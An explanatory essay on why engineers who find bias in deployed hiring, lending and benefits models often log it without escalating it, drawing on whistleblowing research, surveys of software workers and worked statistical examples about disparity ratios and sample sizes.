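# Why engineers record bias in deployed AI models without escalating it

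## What recording, escalating and whistleblowing mean

Employers, lenders and governments use machine-learning models to shortlist job applicants, assess loan requests and select benefit claims for fraud checks. The engineers who maintain these models monitor their results after deployment, and some find that the results are worse for one group of people than for another. An engineer who finds this may take it to someone who can change the model or switch it off, or may only write it in a ticket, notebook or monitoring log, in which case the model keeps running unchanged. Researchers were studying the choice between speaking up and keeping quiet at work long before such models existed, among civil servants and nurses for instance, and much of what anyone can say about engineers draws on that research.

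### Disparity and bias

A disparity is a measured difference in a model's results or errors between groups of people. Bias is a disparity that somebody has judged to be unjustified, which is a separate step from measuring it. A deployed model is one that people already use on real applicants, claimants or customers, so every week of delay does harm.

In a hypothetical case, a company's model screens 14,000 job applications. It shortlists 2,000 of the 10,000 men (20%) and 560 of the 4,000 women (14%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70. At the men's rate, 800 women would have been shortlisted, 240 more than were. Each further batch with the same make-up adds another 240 to that gap. An engineer writes the ratio in the monitoring log and goes back to other work.

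The setting is realistic. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that the software company Workday has to answer allegations that its AI tools unlawfully weeded out applicants at other companies. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule as a rough test of selection rates. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) quotes it from federal guidelines: agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The invented model's ratio of 0.70 fails that test, which is evidence of adverse impact but would not settle allegations like those against Workday either way. According to the National Law Review, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind parts of the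 guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026.

The word "bias" is ambiguous in a log entry. Schwartz and colleagues, writing for the US standards agency NIST, point out that statisticians call a system biased if it errs systematically, whoever the errors affect. American courts look for a decision that treated a person worse because of a trait such as race or sex, or a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed one group. A colleague who reads "possible bias, women 0.70" therefore cannot tell whether the engineer is reporting a measurement or alleging discrimination.

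*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), separates the disparity it measures from the judgement about whether that disparity is discrimination. The model scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit, and refers the riskiest to staff. It referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's referrals only 0.58 times as often. Both ratios lie outside the band from 0.80 to 1.25 that DWP uses to decide whether a difference is large enough to matter. DWP judged that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination, partly because a human makes every final decision and the median delay to a legitimate payment was one day. A reader could accept the figures and still disagree with that judgement. DWP kept the model running and promised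 to retrain it.

### From finding to remedy

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) describes reporting as a sequence of four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and whether to report it. The organisation then decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. For a finding about a model, it helps to divide the process further, because a warning can stop at any of six points.

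1. Notice. Somebody has to break the results down by group, which takes data on who belongs to which group. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could measure. Too few of the claimants its model had flagged had answered the equality questions. A disparity that nobody can compute stops here without anyone having kept quiet.
2. Judge. The engineer decides whether 0.70 reflects chance, a legitimate difference between the applicants, or bias. Doubt on that point can hold a finding back indefinitely.
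3. Record. The engineer writes the finding down. People can skip this step and simply go and talk to someone. It is also the last step an engineer can finish alone.
4. Tell. Someone who could change the model has to hear about it. Near and Miceli expected people who do not know the right channel to hold back, and it is easy to pick a bad one. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, recount an earlier analysis of 33 legal cases of employees fired for whistleblowing. Most of those who had reported internally had gone straight to managers involved in the wrongdoing. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, imagine an equivalent at an AI company: an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, and the research lead, who wants to release the model anyway, threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.
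5. Be heard. The recipient has to grasp the point and treat it as something that needs an answer. In the 868 cases from a British advice line that Vandekerckhove and Phillips analysed, people generally made two or three attempts inside the organisation before going outside, if they went outside at all. People whose first attempt worked have little reason to ring an advice line, so the figure probably overstates how many attempts a typical concern takes.
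6. Act. Someone with authority pauses, retrains or replaces the model, or decides to keep it and gives reasons.

The engineer in the invented case has finished the third step. Nobody who could change the shortlist knows anything yet.

### Three words for what the engineer might do

Recording means writing a concern down where others could find it, without directing it to anyone who must respond. Escalating means taking the concern to a named person with the authority to act and asking for a decision. Silence means knowingly withholding a concern from people who could act on it. An engineer who logs a concern knowing that no decision-maker reads the log is therefore both recording it and being silent about it.

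Whistleblowing is the broadest of these terms and the one people most often misunderstand. Near and Miceli defined it as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". This includes reports to a senior manager or an internal ethics office as well as to a journalist, although in everyday speech the word suggests a leak to a newspaper. Some scholars of the time wanted to reserve the word for complaints made outside the organisation, but Near and Miceli replied that nobody could know whether internal and external reports differ without studying both. Lewis, Trygstad and Vandekerckhove (2026), in *Whistleblowing and Freedom of Expression in Working Life*, still give Near and Miceli's definition as the widely used one, and describe internal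 whistleblowing as reporting to someone inside the organisation with the authority to take action.

Whistleblowing is close to escalation, but an employee can do one without the other. Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing requires an allegation that something is wrong, and excludes suggestions for improving practices that an employee merely dislikes. An engineer who tells the head of product "the ratio is 0.70, I don't know why, do we pause the model?" has escalated without accusing anyone. Sending the log to a reporter is whistleblowing, but it doesn't ask anyone in charge for a decision.

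Whistleblowers seldom think of themselves as whistleblowers at the time. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite interviews with more than 200 American whistleblowers, many of whom became one almost by accident. They told a line manager, then senior management, and each time expected the problem to be fixed. Internal reporting is common even in famous cases. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that half of the first reports in their sample were internal, while at least 83% of the last reports were external.

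### Four hard cases

If the engineer opens a ticket in the team's own backlog titled "Investigate gender gap in shortlisting", they have recorded the problem. Teammates can see the ticket, but none of them has to answer it, and it can sit below feature requests for a year. The same ticket becomes an escalation once the engineer assigns it to the person who can pause the model and asks for a yes or no.

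A line in the model's public documentation has a far larger audience, which might include regulators and journalists. It is still a record, because the employer isn't asking any of them to act. It ordinarily isn't whistleblowing either, because the employer is publishing a description of its own product. Public wording can also contain too little detail to act on. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, an internal DWP analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it examined. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained that document only through a freedom of information request. DWP's annual report did mention a fairness analysis of the model, but the Public Law Project complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that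 the report left out the results and said only, in one line, that they raised no "immediate concerns".

The definitions differ on whether a remark to a manager over lunch counts as reporting. *Internal Reporting*, by the research group Ethical Systems, counts telling anyone about an illegal or immoral practice if the speaker hopes that someone will change it. Several of the writers whom Near and Miceli reviewed would exclude the remark, because they require a complaint to reach someone other than, or in addition to, the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli left the question open for lack of data. Excluding such remarks would be awkward, because people so often begin with one. In a survey of English health service staff that Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite, 52.3% first raised their concern informally with a line manager, and 7.3% did so in writing. Whether the remark is an escalation depends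 on whether the speaker asks for something to be done. An engineer who says only "The women's numbers look a bit low" has not asked for anything, and the manager can easily forget the remark. Unlike the log entry, it reaches someone with authority, but it leaves no record.

An email to a company lawyer looks the most serious of the four. If it alleges unlawful discrimination, it meets Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing, since the lawyer is outside the engineer's chain of command and may be able to get something done. Whether the law also protects the engineer varies by country. Lawyers can rarely retrain or suspend a model themselves, so the email counts as an escalation only if it asks the lawyer to get a decision from someone who can. An email sent "for your files" is only a record.

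### A simple decision rule

Why would a conscientious person stop at the log? A small piece of arithmetic gives one answer. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of how engineers behave. The engineer escalates when

p × q × B > c

where p is the chance that the finding is right, q the chance that speaking leads to a fix, B the value the engineer places on the fix, and c the personal cost of speaking. The cost includes the awkwardness of being wrong as well as any retaliation, meaning harm to a person's job or career because of the report. Let p = 0.7, q = 0.2, B = 100 and c = 20. The left side comes to 14, which is less than 20, and the engineer stays silent. Doubling q to 0.4 raises the left side to 28 and reverses the result. So does halving c to 10.

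Making the engineer more certain of the finding cannot raise the left side above the cost, because even at complete certainty (p = 1) the left side is 20, which only equals the cost. On these numbers, a company that responded to silence by buying better fairness-testing software would be trying to raise the wrong term.

There is some evidence for each part of the rule. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (1985), Miceli and Near surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that observers of wrongdoing were more likely to report it when their evidence was convincing (roughly p) and the wrong was serious (roughly B). Beri and Baker found fear of retaliation in at least 43% of their cases and doubt that anyone would act in at least 40%, but everyone in that sample eventually spoke up, so the figures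 cannot show how often such concerns keep people silent. The closest match to the rule as a whole is *Toward a Theory of Whistleblowing Intentions* (2010), which measured the intentions, not the actions, of 159 experienced IT project managers. Much of the influence of other factors on their willingness to report bad news came through their overall judgement of whether the benefits of reporting outweighed the drawbacks.

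Multiplying the terms instead of adding them also fits Near and Miceli's proposal that a belief in being effective may be a necessary condition for speaking, because the threat of retaliation "becomes irrelevant" if a report will change nothing. In the rule, q = 0 makes the left side zero, so even a trivial downside is enough to keep someone quiet. Researchers call the expectation that speaking will change nothing "futility". Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents put effectiveness among their two most important considerations, compared with about 40% for protection from retaliation.

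The rule's crudest simplification is to treat the choice as a single calculation. Vandekerckhove and Phillips object to this picture in whistleblowing research generally, because people raise a concern, see what happens and decide again, and the American interviewees had almost never foreseen the consequences correctly. The engineer's q and c are guesses, and a manager's first reply will change both. B is also the engineer's own valuation, and the 240 women lose the same places whether it is set at 100 or at 10.

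The same arithmetic gives a different result for recording. A log entry takes a few minutes and confronts nobody, so its burden can be set at 1. It gives the engineer proof of having noticed the bias, should an auditor or a court ever ask, and the value of that proof does not depend on q. If the proof is worth even 5 to the engineer, writing the entry is worthwhile whether or not anyone ever fixes the model.

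## How often engineers stay silent, and the reasons they give

If engineers weigh the chance of a fix against the personal consequences of speaking up, many would likely record their findings without escalating them. Published figures for silence among people who build software range from about a fifth to more than four fifths. Much of that range seems to come from how the questions were worded, and the wording deserves more attention than the percentages.

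### What the surveys count

Engprax (2023), a Scottish company that sells software audits, had the polling firm Survation question 280 software engineers in Britain on one day in October 2023. About 148 of them (53%) had suspected wrongdoing at work, and 75% of those who had spoken up said they met retaliation the last time they did so. According to Computer Weekly's *Software engineers worry about speaking out*, 116 of the engineers had reported wrongdoing to their employer.

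Of the 280 engineers in the sample, 53%, or about 148, suspected wrongdoing, and 116 said they had reported it. If all 116 belong to the group that suspected wrongdoing, 78% of that group reported it and only about 32 people did not. The groups may not match exactly, since the two questions could have covered different periods or jobs, but 116 is still 41% of the whole sample. These figures suggest that speaking up is fairly common and often painful, although Junade Ali, the computer scientist who ran the study, told Computer Weekly about workplaces where the culture makes it rare.

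Among those who stayed silent, 59% cited possible retaliation from management and 44% from colleagues. A quarter feared social rejection, according to ITPro's *Workplace retaliation is stopping software engineers from speaking out over malpractice*, and 16% said their organisation had no policy or procedure for reporting. If only 32 people answered, 59% is 19 people, and the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. Engprax's margin of 5.85 points applies to the full sample of 280.

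The poll defined wrongdoing as anything from bribery and fraud to breaches of legal obligations, including discrimination. A biased model fits that definition once an engineer has concluded that it breaks the law. Someone who saw an unexplained selection ratio of 0.70 could honestly answer that they had never suspected wrongdoing. The 78% therefore excludes anyone who was still unsure whether the disparity was real.

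Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) asked a broader question in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* and got a similar answer. They recruited 217 software practitioners through the paid-survey platform Prolific and showed them a list of ethical issues, such as privacy, accessibility and accountability. Of these practitioners, 123 said their employer's software raised some of the issues. Of the 122 who answered the next question, 23 (19%) said they rarely or never gave their views on these issues to higher-level colleagues.

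The survey question covers habits across a whole job, so a practitioner who raised nine small matters but stayed silent about a tenth, serious one would count among the 99. The sample is also unusual, since white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones each made up about 28% of it. Women reported speaking to their superiors more often than men did, but the survey cannot separate the effects of sex, race and country. Of 180 respondents, 67 (37%) said their employer rarely or never considered how a new feature might affect demographic groups differently. Engineers at such companies may have no findings of bias to escalate because nobody has checked for it.

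In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a much higher figure from a survey by Movchan Agency. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

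The 82% includes anyone who stayed silent at least once, even if they wrote to their boss the next day. It also includes people who kept quiet only about an exaggerated product demonstration, which is a concern about capability rather than harm to anyone. The figure is therefore consistent with most engineers eventually reporting serious wrongdoing.

Movchan, which ran the survey, is a public relations firm whose business is getting press coverage. Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, reported three months earlier that the firm had pitched stories to journalists through invented publicists, some with AI-generated faces. That doesn't make the survey false, but it is a reason not to take the 82% figure on trust. Without a known sample size and recruitment method, the figure cannot be used to estimate how common silence is. At most, it suggests that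 some AI workers recognise the experience.

The software vendor Writer surveyed employees in general, most of whom presumably use AI tools rather than build them. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reported that 28% had seen such tools produce output that was dangerously wrong, unethical or biased, and that three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally. The 116 engineers in the British poll illustrate that feeling unsafe isn't the same as keeping quiet.

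| Survey | Who answered | What the question was about | "Silent" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 122 software practitioners who saw ethical issues | How often they gave their views to higher-level colleagues | 19% (rarely or never) |
| Engprax | 280 software engineers | Whether they had reported wrongdoing | About 22% of those who suspected any, if the groups match |
| Writer, reported by HRreview | Employees in general | Whether they felt safe reporting harmful AI behaviour | About 30% |
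| Movchan, reported by Mousicos | AI workers | Whether they had ever kept quiet in a meeting because speaking felt risky | 82% |

Neither these surveys nor the interview studies of engineers measure the share of recorded bias findings that nobody escalates. To measure it, researchers would need to go through a company's records, such as a year of tickets and monitoring logs, pick out every entry that notes a difference between groups, and trace whether anyone with authority over the model received it and what that person decided. Companies own these records and have little reason to share them with researchers.

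Surveys measure this silence poorly because an engineer who logged a disparity but told nobody may sincerely say they reported it. Such answers can be counted as reports, so the lower figures in the table could understate how often engineers stay silent.

### What stops them

Interviews cannot measure how many engineers stay silent, but they show the reasons better than tick-box surveys do. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on, what they did about it, and what made that easier or harder. They received 115 responses over 87 days in 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They advertised on Twitter, programming forums and the blog of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, so the sample consists of people who had an experience they wanted to share. The researchers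 rule out any conclusion about how common a given concern is. Few of the concerns were about bias. Military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance came up most often, and only three respondents' concerns were categorized as inequality.

When asked what had made it harder to act, one respondent wrote only "Money." An interviewee described Indian colleagues on H-1B visas, who must quickly find another job or leave the United States if they lose theirs. Another interviewee raised a concern with a director in the aid sector, who replied that the sector was small and that the interviewee's career in it was more or less over.

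All of these raise c, the personal cost in the decision rule, but by very different amounts for different people. One respondent who dropped a client over an ethical concern credited "a decent savings", and an interviewee had just received life insurance money after a father's death. The same finding about the same model could reach a decision-maker or stay in the log depending on who was checking the monitoring that week.

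Hostile and authoritarian managers discouraged people from speaking up, but pleasant ones sometimes did too. Explaining what had made it harder, one respondent wrote, "The boss was a friendly chap", and another mentioned the owners' attempts at bonding. An interviewee who worked remotely found that distance from the manager helped, because the manager's opinion mattered less. A friendly boss is less likely to punish an engineer but more unpleasant to disappoint. A handful of remarks can't show which effect is stronger, but they are a reason to distinguish friendliness from psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks.

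The organisation's priorities made a great difference. One interviewee saw a problem investigated on one project and his concern dismissed on another. The first problem was in software that simulated construction cranes. Everyone was on edge after several high-profile crane accidents, and a big investigation traced the fault to a data entry error. On the other project, he had to round down the GPS coordinates of properties in a system that assessed eligibility for insurance, which would have wrongly denied some people cover. He proposed adding a "maybe" result for properties near a boundary, so that someone would check them. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

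The insurance project comes closest in the study to a model that treats some people worse than others. The engineer did everything right. He explained the error, went to someone with authority and brought a fix. The effect on his later behaviour is more useful for understanding silence. He told Widder and colleagues that he approached most new jobs trying not to get too involved, so that he could leave easily if asked to do something unethical. The next company's records will make an engineer like that look as if he never had a concern.

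Another reason applies especially to models already in use. An interviewee suspected that a telecoms product he was improving served government surveillance, but felt he had no power over it because it "was already deployed" and he was only making minor upgrades. For the people affected, deployment is a reason to speak up, since that is when harm begins to accumulate. But it also makes objections harder to act on within an organisation. An unresolved objection may delay a launch, but once the product is running, the engineer has to persuade someone to stop something that already works as far as most colleagues can tell.

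People whose job is to raise such problems describe similar pressures. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), most of them current or former AI ethics staff at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of those who agreed would not let the researchers record them. Any interview study of silence has this problem, because the people with the most to keep quiet about are the most likely to refuse.

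Dave, as the study calls him, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected that if a problem surfaced close to a launch or after it, he would be the one to spot it and would "basically need to be the whistle-blower", with no protection and too little seniority to make the decision himself. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said it was risky to be loud about "putting more brakes" on a product because the process didn't allow for it. Noticing harm was central to both their jobs. An ordinary engineer, whose promotion depends on launches and performance metrics, is in a weaker position to raise concerns than they were.

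It can also be hard to find anyone to tell. One intern had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. When Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

A director in the same study said he had never noticed a fairness problem near or after a launch. He said the company was well managed and such issues "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. A senior manager who hears of no problems has no easy way to tell whether a model is fair or the team is staying quiet, and this director had assumed the former.

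The interviews most relevant to this subject also provide some of the thinnest evidence. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) asked AI practitioners in North America specifically about bias. The number of participants is given as nine in the abstract, ten in a table and eleven in one passage. Some were referred by other participants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in an independent sample.

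One data scientist in Malone-Gawu's study said, "Even when we see the bias, it is not always actionable." The data scientist added that a person can point out the bias but must still deliver the product. A consultant said that ethical checks slow the work down and come second to delivery dates. In these accounts, people on the team see the bias and mention it, but still ship the product. The pattern isn't inevitable, since another participant's company had successfully built ethics checks into its ordinary development cycle.

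### Fear and futility

Two expectations recur in these accounts, that speaking up will harm the speaker and that it will do no good. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, two American management scholars, gave both a central place in *Organizational Silence* (2000). They argued that employees who compare experiences can come to share these beliefs so widely that the organisation develops a "climate of silence". Their paper is theoretical and puts much of the blame on managers, who dislike negative feedback and often assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that dissent is unhealthy. Managers with those assumptions tend to centralise decisions and create few ways for employees to report bad news.

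The same two scholars, with Patricia Hewlin, then interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. That is close to Movchan's 82%, and both figures include people who recalled only one occasion. The reason people gave most often was fear of being seen negatively, for instance as a troublemaker or complainer, and of damaging relationships they valued. They mentioned formal punishment less often than the whistleblowing literature might suggest, and many thought that speaking up would make no difference.

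In the decision rule, fear raises c and futility lowers q, so they call for different remedies. A credible promise against retaliation that cut c from 20 to 10 would be enough to make the engineer in the earlier example speak. A colleague who has seen several tickets lead to no fix puts q at 0.05 instead of 0.2, which cuts the left side from 14 to 3.5. Even with the promise, the colleague would stay silent unless they believed the chance of a fix was at least one in seven. Seeing one earlier report lead to a change might do more than any policy to raise that estimate.

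Engineers report fear and a sense of futility separately. The two leading reasons in the Engprax poll are both fears, but an interviewee of Widder and colleagues who worked for a payday lender described no threat. He objected to the business itself, so raising his concern would have meant asking the founders to close the company, and he imagined them answering, "Alright, leave, I guess."

The survey by Olson and colleagues offers some statistical support for futility as a reason for silence. Of 121 respondents, 30 said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed an ethical issue, and 31 of 116 said that sharing their views rarely or never influenced the final product. Respondents who spoke to superiors more often were also more likely to say that it changed something (a rank correlation of 0.585, where 1 would be a perfect match). People may speak up more where it works, but it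 is just as possible that persistent people get results, or that some employers make both more likely. A single survey is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Fear can also produce a sense of futility. When a manager punishes someone for reporting a problem, onlookers learn that speaking up is dangerous and usually also that the problem wasn't fixed. A manager who thanks everyone warmly but never changes anything teaches only that reporting is futile. That manager's team can fall silent without anyone being afraid, and it would score very well on a staff survey about fear.

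### Unspoken rules about speaking up

All of this assumes that engineers think the matter over. James Detert and Amy Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), argued that often they don't. Through four studies, beginning with interviews at a large multinational company, they identified five beliefs about speaking to superiors that people take for granted and seldom examine:

- The boss identifies with the way things are done now and will take criticism of it personally.
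- You need solid data, or a solution, before you say anything.
- You don't go over your boss's head.
- You don't embarrass the boss in front of other people.
- Speaking up damages careers.

Nearly all of these rules apply to an engineer who sees a disparity in the monitoring log. The team lead may have built the model, and only someone two levels up may be able to pause it. The chart would naturally come up at the weekly review, which many people attend. The rule about embarrassing the boss may also explain some of the silence in Movchan's survey, since the survey asked about meetings, where that rule applies.

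The demand for solid data probably does the most harm when the finding is about bias, because such data are rarely solid. One group may be small, half the applicants may have left the ethnicity question blank, or the cause may be unclear. An engineer who waits for another month of results can feel scrupulous, and colleagues would probably agree. Meanwhile, in the invented hiring case, the gap grows by another 240 women with every batch.

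Sometimes the demand for evidence is explicit. The intern with three bosses was trying to show that an AI product needed to be slowed down to make it more responsible. His team had to find evidence that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, and he told Ali and colleagues that he never saw evidence that concrete. An engineer who has worked under this standard could easily keep applying it at the next employer, even if nobody there has asked for it.

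That possibility makes the theory hard to reconcile with the decision rule. In Detert and Edmondson's account, people pick up these beliefs over a lifetime of dealing with authority and apply them without checking whether their present boss fits the description. The engineer thinks "I can't bring this to her yet" automatically, without first estimating q and c and finding their product too small. In their later questionnaire studies, people who held the beliefs more strongly stayed silent more, even after the researchers controlled for other features of the person and the workplace. The measures were self-reports, so some respondents may have adopted the beliefs afterwards to excuse their silence.

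A defender of the rule can answer that a habit is a calculation someone made earlier and remembered. Many bosses do resent criticism, and someone who has learned this twice doesn't need to work it out again. On this reading, the calculation explains how the habit formed, but not much about what an engineer is thinking at the time.

The two accounts still lead to different predictions. If engineers weigh the consequences of speaking up, they should start reporting bad news soon after learning that a new manager welcomes it. If they stay silent out of habit, they will continue after the manager who gave them reason to has left, and the new manager's invitation to speak up will change little. The habit also persists because engineers who never raise a half-finished finding never learn that their manager would have welcomed it. Detert and Edmondson's evidence makes it hard to believe that calculation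 explains all of the silence, but it doesn't show how much is calculation and how much is habit in any given team.

### What people expect to do, and what they do

In 2012 the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published *To Defy or Not to Defy*, an experiment that gave students in Amsterdam a chance to report an unethical study. An experimenter described sensory deprivation research done elsewhere, in which participants had panicked, some had hallucinated, and the researchers had refused to let people stop. He said he wanted to repeat it with students, and asked each student to write a message persuading friends to join, using enthusiastic adjectives and not mentioning the dangers. He then left the student alone for several minutes in a room with research ethics committee forms and a mailbox to put them in.

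Of the 149 students, 114 (77%) wrote the message as instructed, 21 (14%) refused but reported nothing, and 14 (9%) reported the study to the committee. The researchers had also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Of these, 65% said they would report it, and fewer than 4% thought they would comply. They expected 37% of their fellow students to report it.

Some conditions favoured reporting. The wrong was blatant, the form was within reach, students could use it anonymously, and nobody's salary was at stake. But the students had only a few minutes to decide, and a stern stranger was giving them orders. An engineer has weeks and can consult colleagues. The extra time might give a hesitant engineer the courage to report, or it might let the ticket slip down the backlog. The 9% can't be assumed to hold for software companies, and neither can the 78% from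 the British poll, which relies on people's accounts of their own past conduct.

The gap between 65% and 9% is more useful than either number because much of the research on whistleblowing asks people what they would do. The study of 159 IT project managers that fitted the decision rule well, for example, measured intentions. Developers may predict their own behavior less favorably than students do. IT Brew (2026) reported on a paper by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and in IT Brew's summary, most engineers admitted that they would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position. Perhaps people who have already been in that position predict their behavior more accurately. When engineers tell their company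 that they would report a biased model, their answers mainly show how they would like to behave.

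## Doubt about whether a disparity is bias

An engineer who sees a shortlisting ratio of 0.70 has to work out whether anything is wrong, which the students in Amsterdam did not have to do. More results can show whether the gap is due to chance, but they will not settle what counts as fair. An engineer who waits for both answers may never report anything.

### Why a disparity is harder to report than a crash

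When a model crashes, the monitoring software raises an alert, users complain, and nobody disputes that something is broken. A model that shortlists too few women still returns a valid score for every applicant. No single rejection looks odd, because the model in the invented case also rejects 80% of the men. The gap appears only when somebody sorts thousands of results by sex and compares the rates.

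Deciding whether a disparity is bias takes data that the company may not hold. Chen, Storchan and Kurshan (2021), researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan, warned in *Beyond Fairness Metrics* that statistical methods are of limited use for estimating discrimination when nobody knows who belongs to the group at risk. DWP published no figures for sex or race in 2025 because it analyses such a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have answered the question about it. The precaution is sound because people who skip the question may differ from those who answer it.

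Developers who build on other companies' models complain about the tools as well. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 86 of them to rate their agreement with a list of difficulties. Agreement averaged 4.20 out of 5 for gaps in monitoring systems, 4.13 for unreliable methods and 4.09 for missing benchmarks. These scores cover all kinds of safety problems, not only biased output. An interviewee in the same study described testing a language model by picking some questions at random and checking whether the answers were safe. That might catch an offensive answer, but it would not reveal a gap between 20% and 14%.

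### Equal error rates and unequal shortlists

Even complete data can support opposite conclusions. Suppose that 250 men and 250 women apply for a job, and that 50 of the men but 30 of the women are qualified. The share of each group that is qualified, 20% of men and 12% of women, is its base rate. The model shortlists 80% of qualified applicants and, by mistake, 5% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex.

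| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 250 | 250 |
| Qualified | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 10 | 11 |
| All shortlisted | 50 (20%) | 35 (14%) |
| Qualified share of the shortlist | 80% | 69% |

The model's error rates are the same for both sexes, so someone comparing them would call it even-handed. But it shortlists women at 0.70 times the men's rate, the same ratio as in the engineer's log, and someone comparing shortlisting rates would say it disadvantages women. Someone checking how many of the shortlisted people are qualified might say it favours women, since 31% of the shortlisted women are unqualified, compared with 20% of the men.

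All three have done their sums correctly. Let t be the share of qualified applicants whom the model shortlists, f the share of unqualified ones, and b the base rate. Then

share shortlisted = tb + f(1 − b)

qualified share of the shortlist = tb / [tb + f(1 − b)]

If t and f are the same for both sexes but b differs, the first quantity must differ in any model that does better than guessing, and the second must also differ unless f is zero. A perfect model would shortlist all 50 qualified men and all 30 qualified women, which would lower the ratio to 0.60, so making this model more accurate would make the number in the log look worse.

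This all depends on how "qualified" is measured, however. If the label comes from past managers' ratings, and those managers marked women down, the 12% base rate is a product of bias and the equal error rates prove very little. The employer also never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. A ratio of 0.70 could come from a fair model or an unfair one, and the engineer can't determine which from the log. Choosing a measure means deciding which errors matter most, and for whom, which is rarely an engineer's decision alone. That is a good reason to escalate, but engineers can easily mistake it for a reason to hold back.

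### Sixteen out of 120

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the lower shortlisting rate of the 4,000 women in the running example. The 95% interval around their 14%, meaning the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs only from about 13% to 15%, well below the men's 20%. Chance is harder to rule out for small groups. If 120 of these women are over 50 and the model shortlists 16 of them, their rate is 13.3%. The ratio to the men's rate is 0.67, slightly worse than for women overall, but the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%. That range includes 20%, so by the usual standard the engineer can't rule out parity with the men.

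The engineer needs data on about 257 women over 50 to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between their 13.3% rate and the men's 20%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. (This treats the men's rate as known, which is reasonable with 10,000 men.) If 120 women over 50 apply each quarter, getting data on the other 137 will take more than three further months. Smaller gaps take much longer to detect. If the women's true rate is 16%, exactly four-fifths of the men's, the engineer needs data on about 750 women, which would take more than fifteen further months.

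The figures are some evidence of a problem even though they don't rule out parity, but it is easy to go from "we can't rule out parity" to "there's no evidence of a problem". If the true rate were 20%, the model would shortlist 16 or fewer out of 120 only about one time in 25. 20% is also an odd starting assumption for this group, because the same model shortlists women in general at 14%. The result is about six times as likely if the true rate is 14% as if it is 20%. The engineer has no grounds for saying that women over 50 fare worse than younger women, but they probably do fare worse than men.

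### "I should wait until I am sure"

Add the unspoken rule that nobody should bring the boss anything but solid data, and these numbers turn into an argument for silence:

1. Reporting bias that turns out not to exist does harm.
2. I am not yet sure that this disparity is bias.
3. More data will make me sure.
4. Waiting does little harm in the meantime.
5. So I should wait before I tell anyone.

Premise 1 is mostly true and premise 2 is true. Premise 3 is true only of doubt about whether the disparity is due to chance. Data from more applicants will narrow the interval, but it can't settle whether to compare error rates or shortlisting rates, or show whether the managers' ratings were fair. For women as a whole, another batch would not reduce the doubt that remains after 4,000 results.

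Premise 4 might hold for a model still in testing, but this one is deployed. At the measured rate, it will shortlist about nine fewer of the next 137 women over 50 than it would at the men's rate, and the gap for women as a whole will keep growing. Chen and colleagues point out that evidence of wrongdoing is often hard to collect until the problem is too big to ignore, so delaying action to collect it risks harm. The harm can also compound where a model's decisions shape the data that people later use to judge or retrain it, as in lending.

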